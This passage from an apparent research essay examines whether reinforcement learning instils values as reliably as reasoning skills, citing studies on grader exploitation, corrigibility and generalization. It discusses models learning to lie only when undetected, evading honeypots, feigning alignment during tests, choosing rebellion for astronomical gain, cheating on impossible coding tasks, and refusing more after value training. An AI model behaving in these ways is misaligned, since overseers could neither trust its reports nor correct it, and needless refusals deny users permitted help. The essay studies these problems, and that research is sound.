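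"Close enough" is also hard to define. A network might behave almost exactly as a corrigible one would, yet need a very different internal structure to become fully corrigible. A system could also leave the basin because of good intentions. For example, an assistant might resolve to obey its supervisor in everything unless the supervisor tries to hurt a particular friend. The exception looks decent and may never matter, but it means the assistant would resist correction in that case.

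Christiano's most important concession is that corrigibility learned through training can fail in unfamiliar situations, as anything else learned that way can, and that it doesn't protect against such failures by itself. Those are the situations where critics expect alignment to fail. If a model's wish to be corrected generalizes, the basin argument gives a reason to expect small errors in its other values to shrink, but whether that wish generalizes is part of the original dispute.

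### Skills without an outside check

If values are fragile because nothing outside the model corrects them, some skills should be fragile for the same reason. No program can verify that a poem is good or that a condolence letter is tactful. Byrnes names moral philosophy, macroeconomics and running a business as fields without an external source of perfect judgment. He had heard that RL on checkable problems made early reasoning models slightly worse at poetry, though he was unsure what to make of this.

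People improve even at skills that nobody can check mechanically. Byrnes imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with only pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, despite having no new data or proof-checking software. He credits their discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together, which also improves with practice. Perhaps a model could improve its values in the same way. It might notice that it condemns manipulation in others while manipulating its own users, and try to resolve the conflict.

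A model that manipulates people but condemns manipulation could resolve the conflict either by giving up manipulation or by no longer condemning it. In mathematics, a contradiction means that some assumption is false, and a bad repair tends to produce more contradictions, but a model that consistently accepts manipulation need not run into any. Byrnes similarly argues that the world provides endless evidence about what is true and which plans work, but none about what is good.

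Tact does get some outside correction, because tactless remarks offend people and a speaker who wants to be tactful can learn from their reactions. But this correction comes from people rather than from the laws of physics, and it works only on someone who cares about the reactions. Taste and tact are therefore evidence against the claim that skills in general correct themselves, but not against the narrower claim that ultimate aims don't correct themselves. They also suggest that, for RL, whether developers can check something may matter more than whether it is a skill or a value, in which case a model's tact and honesty might generalize equally badly.

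### Predictions that experiments could check

Soares's version of the argument is difficult to test before the sharp left turn it predicts. He said he wouldn't treat good answers to moral questions as evidence against him, because he expects them from systems that haven't yet made that turn. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing systems pass certain levels of capability without such a turn, but he couldn't specify the levels. He acknowledged that people who doubt him now may keep doubting him until it is too late.

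Researchers could test the Goodfire essay's claims on current models because, according to the essay, skills already correct themselves all the time in small ways. They could train one model with mathematics rewards and another with honesty rewards, putting the same proportion of systematic errors into each set. If the essay is right, the mathematics model should still improve on many untrained problems, while the honesty model should carry the behaviour that the errors rewarded into new situations. If both models degraded equally, the supposed difference between skills and values would look much smaller.

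In a more direct experiment, researchers would implant the essay's two faults in separate copies of a model, the habit about logarithms in one and the wish for dependence in the other. They would then give both copies long tasks, tools and time to reflect, without telling them what to fix. If the argument is right, the logarithm errors will become rarer as the model does more checking, but the wish for dependence will not reliably fade. If Christiano's reply is right, however, copies first trained to welcome correction should report the wish or help to remove it, even without training on dependence in particular. If the wish also faded in copies that had not been trained to welcome correction, that would be evidence against the essay's claim about values.

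To test the basin, researchers would need several generations of models. They could start with models that welcome correction to different degrees and let each one help design its successor's training. If the basin exists, models above some threshold should produce successors more open to correction than themselves. The critics are right if those successors are merely better at appearing open to it. The experiment on dependence has the same problem, because a model could hide the wish if it knows its testers disapprove. Researchers would need to look for the wish where the model has no reason to expect a test, or measure the model's internal activity as OpenAI did.

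## The argument that feedback on values is weaker and cannot be checked

A critic can accept that values and skills are equally learnable and still expect RL to teach skills more reliably, because a model grader's score is closer to an opinion than a verifier's verdict is. Critics object first that graders make more mistakes than verifiers, and that models learn to exploit those mistakes during training. They also object that nobody can establish whether a grader's verdict on values is right. A better grader would answer the first objection, but if the second is correct, developers may not be able to tell which grader is better.

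### How training finds a grader's mistakes

Like GRPO, many RL methods penalize drift from the starting model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the ideal result of maximizing reward minus this penalty:

π*(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here y is a possible output, π0(y) is its probability before training, and π*(y) is its probability after ideal training. The reward is r(y), and β is the strength of the penalty for drift. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results to add up to 100%. Training therefore multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. When the penalty is weak, 1/β is large, and even a slight difference in reward changes the probabilities a lot.

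Suppose that 30% of a model's outputs are good at the start. Another 0.3% are bad but fool the grader, such as flattering replies that read as kind. The other 69.7% are plainly bad. The grader passes good outputs at a rate of 0.90, the fooling ones at 0.99 and the plainly bad ones at 0.10, and each output's reward is its pass rate. Dividing the result for good outputs by the result for fooling ones cancels the rescaling, a step that *GARDO* (2025) uses to explain reward hacking in diffusion models:

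good ÷ fooling = (0.30 ÷ 0.003) × exp((0.90 − 0.99)/β) = 100 × exp(−0.09/β)

Good outputs start out 100 times as likely as the other group. The two groups become equally likely when 0.09/β equals ln(100), which is about 4.6, so 1/β is about 51.

| 1/β | Good | Fooling | Plainly bad | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 0.3% | 69.7% | 34% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 90% |
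| 25 | 91% | 9% | almost none | 91% |
| 51 | 50% | 50% | almost none | 94% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% | almost none | 99% |

At first, training mostly replaces plainly bad outputs with good ones, and the share of good outputs peaks at nearly 98% when 1/β is about 8.6. After that, fooling outputs start to replace good ones, although the average pass rate keeps rising. With a perfect verifier, which would give good outputs 1 and all others 0, fewer than one output in a million would be a fooling output by the time 1/β reached 10, and more training would remove even those. This is why critics say that more training helps reasoning and harms values.

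The result depends on how the grader ranks the two groups, and hardly at all on its overall accuracy. If the grader passed 85% of the fooling outputs instead of 99%, its accuracy on the model's starting outputs would change by only about 0.04 percentage points, but training would remove the fooling outputs instead of favouring them.

The same reasoning explains why a noisy grader can be harmless. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues modelled GRPO with a grader that makes random errors. They found that the direction of learning depends on J, the rate at which the grader passes good outputs minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. If J is above zero, the bad outputs eventually die out and noise mainly slows the process, but if J is below zero, the bad outputs take over.

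In the example, the grader's J starts at a seemingly safe level of about 0.80, but it falls during training because the bad outputs that survive are increasingly the ones it wrongly passes. J reaches zero exactly where the share of good outputs peaks. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast from experiments that added errors to an arithmetic verifier. Random errors only delayed learning, while systematic false passes could make it stall or collapse, even if they were rare at the start.

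β is a setting that developers choose, so a longer run doesn't automatically increase 1/β. However, some developers regularly replace the reference copy with the newest version of the model, which lets the drift build up. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) shows for diffusion models that, under ideal conditions, the effective 1/β then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If each round had a 1/β of 5, the fooling outputs in the example would overtake the good ones in the eleventh.

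A model also has to produce an output that fools the grader before training can reward it. R1-Zero generated 512 answers per step, so if 0.3% of answers fooled the grader, a typical step would include one or two of them. A trick with a one-in-a-billion chance per answer might never appear in training.

The contrast with reasoning is overstated, because real verifiers also accept some wrong answers, which models can exploit. For values, the example suggests that developers should stop training at the peak, but they couldn't find it from the grader's scores alone, because those keep rising after it.

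### What the training record can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that keeping better records doesn't solve this problem. Suppose developers save every prompt, output, score and update from a training run. Only the verifier's verdicts affected the training, so the record would look the same whether all the accepted outputs were correct or some were not, and no monitor that uses the record alone can tell which.

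Knowing that some accepted outputs are bad doesn't help much. Suppose there are two groups of accepted replies, A and B. The record is equally consistent with A being good and B bad, or the reverse. An update that makes B rarer would improve the model in the first case and make it worse in the second. Moya and colleagues show that no method using only the record can guarantee fewer bad outputs without losing good ones. This result applies to the drift penalty too, because it uses only the model and the verifier.

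This is a worst-case result, which treats any division of the accepted outputs as possible. Developers usually know more, for instance that an empty reply to a grieving user isn't kind. This knowledge comes from outside the record, and Moya and colleagues show that outside knowledge can fix the problem. They used audits, which reveal whether particular accepted outputs are correct. In their experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on partial auditing reversed the decline.

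A grader is weak but checkable if someone can find the right verdict by spending more time or money, because developers can then measure its errors and correct them. When nobody can find the right verdict, developers have nothing to audit the grader against. Critics give three reasons to think this is often the case for values.

### No answer key

If unit tests miss a bug, a programmer can write more tests, or users will eventually run into it. But a second judge checking whether a grader was right to call a reply fair can only add another opinion. Asking people what they want doesn't resolve this either, because what they say they want can differ from what they choose, and both can differ from what they are glad of later. Developers have to decide which of these to use as the standard before they can measure a grader's error rate.

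This difficulty is easy to exaggerate. Most people would reject a plan for mass killing if they understood it. They disagree more often about borderline cases, where a wrong verdict usually does less harm. Some questions about conduct also have factual answers, such as whether a model ran the tests it claims to have run. The problem is more serious when the judges don't understand what the model is doing.

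This argument is central to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. He thinks overseeing systems less capable than people shouldn't be very hard. A person can read a transcript of what the system did, decide whether anything is wrong, and adjust the training. With a more capable system, he writes, "you have no way of obtaining ground truth", because its actions may be too complex for the overseer to understand and its faults too subtle to notice.

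In late 2025, Hubinger didn't think developers had reached this point. He considered most current language models fairly well aligned, and thought people could still understand their behaviour by reviewing it directly. Some transcripts were so long that reviewers needed a model's help, but he thought this was because they contained so much work, not because the work was beyond human understanding. On his account, people can still mostly check the values of current models.

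### Conduct and motive

A correct proof is equally useful whatever the model's motive for writing it, so it doesn't matter that a verifier can't detect the motive. Motives matter for values because developers want models to keep behaving well in new situations. A model that tells the truth because lies get caught may stop when nobody can check, whereas one that cares about honesty probably won't. Hubinger describes this part of the problem as making sure that models behave well "for the right reasons".

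Byrnes, in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), argues that ordinary rewards can't distinguish between never lying and never getting caught, because the penalty applies only to lies the grader catches. Suppose a grader catches 95 of every 100 lies a model might tell. A model that tells only the other five scores as well as one that never lies, and it scores higher if the grader prefers a pleasing lie to an awkward truth.

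Byrnes's argument depends on that last condition. If undetected lies never earned more reward than honesty, both policies would earn the same reward, and training might produce the simpler rule of never lying. He expects the model to discover that sneaky rule-breaking does earn more, and he thinks it can learn a complicated rule if that rule increases its reward, just as a game-playing program can learn that Pac-Man should avoid ghosts except when they turn blue.

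Developers could set honeypots, traps in which the model appears to have a chance to misbehave unobserved. Byrnes supports using them as a check but doubts that they change what a model wants. He imagines a prisoner whom the guards have caught and punished after several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the front door open, the prisoner will still leave, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail but did not make him want freedom any less.

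This argument is weaker if, as *Reward is not the optimization target* argues, reward mainly strengthens the patterns of thought that led to it and the trained model need not pursue reward at all. Penalizing the lies a grader catches could then weaken whatever produces lies in general, including those the grader misses. Byrnes is also mostly concerned with future AI that learns the way human brains do, and he extends the argument to language models only if most of their ability comes to depend on RL instead of pre-training. But large-scale RL, which the proposal relies on, brings models closer to that condition.

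More varied training may not help either. In CoinRun, moving the coin separated the intended goal of reaching it from the habit of running right. But every environment that uses a grader rewards what the grader approves of, so variety alone can't separate good conduct from conduct that pleases graders. Separating them would require cases where the grader would approve of the wrong thing, and someone who could recognise and correct those cases. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse RL makes models more likely to start reasoning about reward. Ruling out a desire for reward wouldn't prove that a model is honest, though. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other, similar motives are at least as plausible.

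Hubinger hopes that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can provide some of the missing evidence. A more capable model may get better at pretending to be aligned during tests, but he sees no clear reason why it would also get better at doing so without thinking about the deception.

### Stakes that training can't reproduce

Even a grader that could read motives would need suitable cases to grade. *Variance of value* considers three ways to prepare a model for decisions that affect the whole world. It rules out training on real ones, because each mistake could destroy much of what people want to protect. Developers could add convincing imitations, but these become less useful as models get better at recognising them. The best option is to train the model on small decisions and rely on it to extrapolate, which should get easier as models get smarter, but the essay still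 predicts that extrapolation will fail.

One reason it gives is that when an RL method trains a network to predict future reward, the network probably won't give correct values that are orders of magnitude larger than any in its training. This doesn't apply directly to GRPO, which has no such network, but GRPO loses information about stakes in another way, by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. A group of two good and two bad replies therefore produces the same update whether the bad ones would have wasted ten minutes of a user's time or killed her.

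*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* reports a more hopeful result from an experiment testing whether caution learned with small sums carries over to enormous ones. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to prefer safer gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then had it choose between cooperating with people for a likely but limited gain and rebelling for an unlikely but astronomical one. It cooperated about 2% of the time before training and about 70% after the most successful training.

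So a lesson learned at low stakes can carry over, at least partially, to vastly higher stakes. But the model still chose rebellion about a third of the time, which would be far too often if the choice were real. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning and other alternatives to grader-based RL, so it doesn't show how far values trained with RL would generalize. It also couldn't show how a model would behave if it believed it really could seize the resources.

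### Would better graders be enough?

Supporters of the proposal can reply that graders will improve along with the models they grade. Byrnes quotes Christiano as most optimistic about RL when the reward function "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained".

In the worked example, narrowing the grader's preference for fooling outputs helps much more than making those outputs rarer at the start. Cutting the difference in pass rates from 0.09 to 0.009 raises the 1/β at which fooling and good outputs are equally common from about 51 to about 512. Making fooling outputs ten times rarer at the start raises it only to about 77. In both cases, fooling outputs still become more common than good ones once 1/β is large enough. Increasing 1/β favors the good outputs only if the grader passes them more often than the fooling ones.

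More human judgments may not improve graders quickly enough. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested ten reward models trained on different numbers of comparisons between replies. The true benefit of optimizing against them grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the benefit were proportional to that square root, doubling the benefit from 10,000 comparisons would take 10 quadrillion comparisons. But the reward models had only 0.6 billion parameters each, so the experiment doesn't show what more capable graders could achieve.

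Byrnes accepts that AI assistants might keep a model of similar ability from straying far. But he argues that they would still miss some misconduct, and so would teach the model to avoid getting caught. The assistants would also have to be trustworthy, and making them trustworthy is the same problem.

Another reply, from Millidge, is that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. If so, a grader could be less capable than the model and still judge its outputs well. But an advantage that holds only on average isn't enough under heavy optimization. The grader in the example judges about 90% of the starting outputs correctly, and it fails because of the 0.3% that fool it. Graders would need to keep their advantage in nearly every kind of case the model can reach, including cases where the model controls what they see.

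A written specification seems to provide the answer key that training on values otherwise lacks. The grader only has to decide whether a reply follows the document, not whether it is good, and people can catch many errors by checking its verdicts against the text. But part of the problem moves into the document, which may contain mistakes, leave conflicts between principles unresolved, or fail to cover situations its authors didn't foresee.

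Mathematics has the same problem in a milder form. As Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, the proof checker Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Mathematicians can often catch a bad translation by reading the statement. It is harder to predict from a document about values how it will apply to decisions nobody has faced. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a better judge corrects errors in applying a rubric but not errors in the rubric itself.

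Hubinger suggests also using a specification to teach the model what its training is for. He describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents about an AI that panders to reward models. They then rewarded some of the traits in the documents, and the model displayed the others too. If this also works for good traits, developers could reward the ones that are easy to check, and the model would pick up the rest. But the researchers had chosen an undesirable character whose traits they knew how to test for. With a good character, developers would still have no direct way to confirm that the model had the traits they couldn't check.

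## How far reasoning training carries over to new tasks

To test the claim that values should generalize as far as reasoning does, we need to know how far reasoning generalizes, and two studies from 2025 reach very different conclusions. Huan and colleagues concluded that RL on mathematics improves a model broadly. Hu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Breaking Barriers*, concluded that the gains from RL are largely limited to the fields the model was trained on.

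### Training one model on mathematics in different ways

Huan and colleagues first tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models. Those trained with RL transferred their skills better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, regardless of size or family, but the models also differed in their training data and in other ways. To remove most of those differences, the researchers ran a controlled experiment with about 47,000 mathematics problems and three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had only been pre-trained. They trained one copy with RL and two with supervised fine-tuning, one to imitate a larger model's long deliberations and the other to imitate its shorter, direct solutions.

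The copy that imitated long deliberations did almost as well as the RL copy at mathematics, averaging 49.8% on four tests, against 53.8% for RL and 27.7% for the base model. It did much worse than the RL copy on other tasks. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the base model scored 69.2% and the RL copy 70.0%, while the two supervised copies fell to 42.3% and 41.4%. On HaluEval, a test about made-up information, the RL copy rose from 35.7% to 40.7%, while both supervised copies dropped below 4%.

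Huan and colleagues explain this by how much each method changes the model. They measured the change with KL divergence, which grows as a model's word probabilities move further from the original ones. On IFEval it was 0.019 for the RL copy and 0.283 for the copy trained on short solutions. In one example, the models wrote a resignation email. The RL copy departed from the base model's ranking of likely words in 14 places. A supervised copy did so in 158, often to insert words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", because it had learned to deliberate over everything.

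Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, found similar damage in a 4-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions cut its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 43.4% to 10.1%. RL on 5,000 mathematics problems left the score at 43.4%. Neither experiment mixed ordinary conversation into the supervised fine-tuning data, which might have prevented some of the forgetting. Still, both suggest that developers have reason to prefer RL when they want to add something to a model without damaging what it already does well. This should also apply to values if a grader's rewards disturb the model as little as a verifier's do.

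### When gains stay in their own field

Hu and colleagues compared 18 RL-trained models with the models each was trained from. They used 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medicine, law and finance. On average, RL raised accuracy by 2.87 percentage points in the fields a model had trained on and lowered it by 3.19 points in the others.

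Individual models varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 got worse even in their own fields, and six improved outside them. Results were unpredictable even between two sizes of the same coding model, Absolute Zero Reasoner. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 30.1 points at programming and lost 23.3 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained 25.0 at programming and 24.3 elsewhere.

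Since different teams had trained these models in different ways, Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They used GRPO to train three copies of a small reasoning model (1.5 billion parameters), each on 40,000 problems from a single field: mathematics, programming or knowledge questions. None of the copies improved significantly overall outside its own field, and the mathematics and programming copies got significantly worse there. But the mathematics copy did improve at programming, and its losses came from knowledge questions. Hu and colleagues conclude that skills transfer between fields with similar patterns of reasoning. Mathematics and programming both proceed by exact steps, while a legal question may require weighing conflicting evidence in a long document.

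That explanation doesn't fit everything they found. The copy trained on knowledge questions got better at mathematics and worse at knowledge questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that loose reasoning contains the elements of strict reasoning, and that knowledge questions have little in common with one another. Some of the scores may also reflect the format of the answers. One existing model, trained on finance, fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are yes, no or maybe. Guessing would score far higher than that, so the model probably wasn't answering in the required format. Even mathematics and programming don't always improve together. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which mathematics training improved results on logic puzzles by 13.35% but made coding results 3.23% worse.

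### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The transfer ratios below are calculated from each study's published scores. They use gains in percentage points, while Huan and colleagues' index uses relative gains. All the models were trained with RL on mathematics alone.

| Model | Untrained tasks | Gain in mathematics | Gain on untrained tasks | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters (Huan and colleagues) | Other reasoning | 26.2 | 20.8 | 0.80 |
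| Same model | Other reasoning without ACPBench | 26.2 | 9.5 | 0.36 |
| Same model | Tasks needing little reasoning | 26.2 | 7.6 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters (Hu and colleagues) | Programming and knowledge | 6.5 | 1.4 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters (Hu and colleagues) | Programming and knowledge | 3.1 | −1.8 | −0.58 |

Much of the difference probably comes from the models each study started with. A model fresh from pre-training hasn't yet learned to answer questions in the expected way, and almost any training on questions and answers will help it learn to. This may be why all three copies that Huan and colleagues trained gained more than 50 points on the planning test ACPBench, although they had learned mathematics by different methods. Hu and colleagues started with models that could already follow basic instructions, so training couldn't produce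 this easy improvement.

The studies' tasks also differ. Of Huan and colleagues' four other reasoning tests, only the medical exam HeadQA closely resembles the knowledge questions in *Breaking Barriers*. The RL copy gained 2.6 points on that exam, a ratio of 0.10, compared with 0.42 for programming. On comparable tasks, both studies found that mathematics training helps programming more than medicine.

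The two papers also average their results differently. Huan and colleagues weight every benchmark equally, while Hu and colleagues give more weight to benchmarks with more problems. Their main conclusions address different questions and can both be true, since RL can preserve a model's general abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning does and still add little outside the field it trains.

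### Measuring transfer on the same test

A fairer transfer ratio compares two gains on the same test, one from training on something else and one from training directly for that test. Two studies from 2026 make this comparison possible.

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents (models that act over many steps), each in one of five environments: an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. They then tested each agent in all five. The 7-billion-parameter agents gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment they had trained in and 3.4 points in the others. These averages are comparable because both cover the same five environments. The gain in the other environments was 8% of the gain in the training environment, and for the 3-billion-parameter agents it was 7%.

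The skills carried over poorly to new rules and new sets of actions, but far better to harder tasks in the same environment. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger agents only on easy tasks, the agents' scores on hard tasks in the same environment rose by 39.7 points on average. Training on the hard tasks raised those scores by 45.0 points, so training on easy tasks provided 88% of the benefit.

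One of the failures resembles CoinRun. The grid world gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, and the agent came to depend on the list. In the online shop, which provides no such list, its score fell from 28.6 before training to 10.3 after. Skills, like goals, can therefore come to depend on an accidental feature of training.

Yin and colleagues kept the optimizer and the number of prompts fixed and varied the prompts and the source of the reward. Their model initially scored 4.3% on AlpacaEval, where another model judges its conversational replies. Mathematics training with a verifier raised the score to 29.9%, and conversation training with a reward model raised it to 61.2%, so mathematics training produced 45% of the gain from conversation training. On the mathematics test MATH500, conversation training raised the score from 71.6% to 79.2% and mathematics training raised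 it to 79.8%, so conversation training produced 93% of the gain from mathematics training.

Training with a reward model that never saw a reference answer improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training with a verifier did. This supports the case for training values with graders, but it doesn't show that honesty would generalize in the same way, because the conversation tests measure which replies a judge prefers, and a judge can prefer a dishonest reply.

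### Larger models and wider mixtures

These ratios come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, most of which were trained in a single field. Developers of larger models train them on many kinds of task at once. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Super model in 21 environments, including mathematics, programming, puzzles, safety and chat. According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), training in all of them together produced stable gains, while training in only one caused severe losses on other benchmarks. NVIDIA kept this approach for a later model, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single RL stage that covers every available environment.

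A mixture could prevent losses just by including the fields that would otherwise suffer, so evidence of wider generalization has to come from tasks outside the mixture. *DeepSeek-V3.2* provides some. DeepSeek had an AI agent build 1,827 artificial environments, each with its own tools, tasks and a program to check the results. In one task, the model had to plan a three-day trip in which the price of the hotel changed the budget for meals. RL on these tasks alone improved DeepSeek's model on other tests of tool use, but RL restricted to programming and search did not.

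Smaller experiments mostly agree that variety helps, though each result could have another explanation. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that 20,000 artificial problems spread over four coding environments improved a model's mathematics more than 25,000 real contest problems did. However, the two sets differed in where their problems came from as well as in variety. In *EnvFactory* (2026), models got better at unfamiliar tool-use tasks as the number of environments grew from 50 to 75 and then to 85. The second increase helped less, which the researchers attribute to overlap between environments, but it also added only 10 environments rather than 25. Their training combined RL with supervised fine-tuning, so the improvement can't be credited to RL alone.

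*LegoEnv* (2026) is the clearest example of training that carried over poorly. After RL in 1,516 environments, a 27-billion-parameter model's pass rate went from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3%, which was not a statistically significant change. The reward during training kept rising after the pass rate had levelled off, so the model was still improving in its training environments but not on other tasks. *Breaking Barriers* describes a similar pattern in mathematics training, where the gap between trained and untrained fields widened before it stabilised.

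The same environments also show why a large set may contain little variety. Every request in them asked the model to change something, so it was never rewarded for declining to act. After supervised training on them, two weaker models each scored five to eight points lower on a test of recognising irrelevant requests. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a position paper, distinguishes adding tasks under fixed rules from adding environments whose rules and interfaces differ. It argues that only the second prepares a model for unfamiliar rules, which fits the sharp drop that Xi and colleagues found between environments.

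### Where the breadth comes from

None of these experiments varied pre-training, so they can't show how much of a frontier model's breadth comes from pre-training, RL or varied environments. They do suggest that pre-training supplies much of the ability. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, RL on only 1,000 conversation prompts raised the MATH500 score from 71.6% to 76.4%, most of the improvement from 5,000 prompts. A model is unlikely to learn much new mathematics from 1,000 conversations. RL probably made it apply its existing knowledge more carefully, since most of the gain came from fewer reasoning errors and little from better formatting.

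When models train in varied environments, the gains from reasoning training seem not to depend on one format or set of tools, but the models also get direct practice at more kinds of tasks. A frontier model that is good at mathematics, programming, search and office work may have trained on all four, so its breadth doesn't prove that training in one field improved the others. This matters for the proposal to train values the same way, because the range of reasoning models overstates how far RL generalizes on its own.

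### What value training would have to match

The same-test comparison lets researchers compare value training with reasoning training without equating a point of mathematics with a point of honesty. They could reward one copy of a model for honesty in health conversations and a second copy for honesty in software work, then test both on writing and running software. The second copy's gain in honesty would show how much improvement was possible there. Researchers could divide the first copy's gain by the second's and compare the result with the ratios for reasoning, which are about 0.9 for harder tasks in a familiar environment and less than 0.1 for a new environment after training in only one. The published results on training with wide mixtures of tasks don't yet allow the same calculation, but a mixture would probably set a higher standard for value training to match.

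The tests of rewarded traits that OpenAI and others have run would also need to look for traits that got worse. A model that became more honest about medicine but less willing to accept correction would repeat the pattern of the coding model that gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 elsewhere.

Values might generalize as far as reasoning in this sense and still not be safe to rely on. When an agent shops badly, its developers can add a shopping environment to the next training run, which takes time and money. They can't train it on a real opportunity to escape human control, so its values would have to carry over from other situations more reliably than the skills in these experiments did.

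## How far rewarded good conduct carries over to new situations

In June 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI published the most direct test so far of whether rewarded good conduct generalizes. They added RL that rewarded beneficial traits to an otherwise ordinary RL run. The resulting model behaved better on most of their tests, including tests on subjects that the added training had left out. The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because the model also refused more requests and improved less on tests built from real users' conversations.

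### How OpenAI rewarded good conduct

Jagadeesh and colleagues chose fifteen traits. Some are values, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, while others are closer to professional skills. For example, "dense usefulness" means giving a lot of practical value in a short answer, and "bounded initiative" means moving an ambiguous task forward in steps that people can review and reverse. A model could improve on some of these traits just by working more carefully, so the study doesn't test values alone.

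A language model wrote the training conversations. For each one, it received descriptions of a trait and of one of twelve domains, from medicine and law to creative writing and AI research. It had to invent a realistic situation in which neither general helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be good enough. Each conversation had its own rubric.

In one example from Jagadeesh and colleagues, a user writing a blog post about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier, and asks whether it is real. The rubric rewards a reply that clearly retracts the claim, invents no new citations, and separates the evidence on Crohn's from the evidence on ulcerative colitis, a related illness. In another, a director wants brighter lights on a fleet of 620 warehouse robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes, which would mean updating their firmware while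 most of them are working. The rubric favours the least risky plan that would work, with a way to reverse the update and a plain statement of the remaining risk.

These conversations replaced 5% of the data in a standard RL run. The baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on standard data. OpenAI did not train the model on synthetic documents to prepare it for the desired behaviour, so the difference between the two models comes from RL.

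The researchers measured seven of the fifteen traits in conversations the model hadn't seen. The average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607 out of 1, and every trait improved. Openness to correction rose from 0.264 to 0.468, still less than half the maximum even after direct training on this trait.

### Results on untrained tests

Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran 53 public and internal tests, covering areas including deception, reward hacking, scheming and medical advice. Developers had built these tests independently of the trait conversations, although several of the researchers had worked on HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against criteria written by physicians. The beneficial-trait model beat the baseline on 44 of the 53 tests, and its average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.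 The model was significantly worse on three tests, and the researchers don't discuss why.

Several of the 53 tests concern health, which was one of the twelve training domains. The researchers therefore trained another model without any health or science conversations, to see whether good conduct would carry over to a subject missing from its training. This model still improved by similar amounts on ten health and mental health tests.

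They also ran the experiment the other way round and used only health conversations. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests outside health, with 14 significant gains and one significant loss. The average gain was 11.3 points. Higher scores are better in all four of these tests:

| Test outside health | Baseline | Health-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
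| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| Avoiding general misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 (not significant) |

The coding result is the most striking. A model can pass an impossible task only by cheating. Medical conversations contain no lessons about programming tests, so the model must have learned something more general, perhaps to admit when it can't do what someone has asked. OpenAI had earlier found that RL could spread misconduct too. o3-mini, a small reasoning model, became broadly misaligned when researchers rewarded it for giving incorrect information or writing vulnerable code.

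However, a score of 0.400 suggests that the health-only model still cheated on most of the impossible tasks. A separate analysis of such tasks found almost no improvement in the beneficial-trait model trained in all twelve domains, which showed misaligned behaviour 47.3% of the time, compared with 49.7% for the baseline. The size of the effect on cheating therefore seems to depend a lot on the version of the test.

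To check whether the added conversations helped just by exposing the model to difficult situations, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while beneficial-trait RL produced significant gains on seven of them. This is strong evidence that the gains depended on what was rewarded.

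Chance could still account for some of the results. The study's error bars reflect variation between test samples, and the researchers don't report repeating a training run, so the study doesn't show how much two runs of the same recipe would differ. Jagadeesh and colleagues also didn't predict the health finding, which they say surprised them at first and partly inspired the study. But luck alone is unlikely to explain why three separately trained models improved when the reward targeted good conduct, while the model with the helpfulness reward did not.

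The model trained only on health improved on average at least as much as the one trained in twelve domains, although the two averages cover different tests. Proponents expect variety in training to make values generalize, but the study doesn't show whether the other eleven domains added anything.

### How much of the gain is better conduct

A model can avoid misbehaving by refusing to act, and the beneficial-trait model refused more often than the baseline. Refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. The largest increase was on a test about users who rely on the model emotionally, where they went from 7% to 40%.

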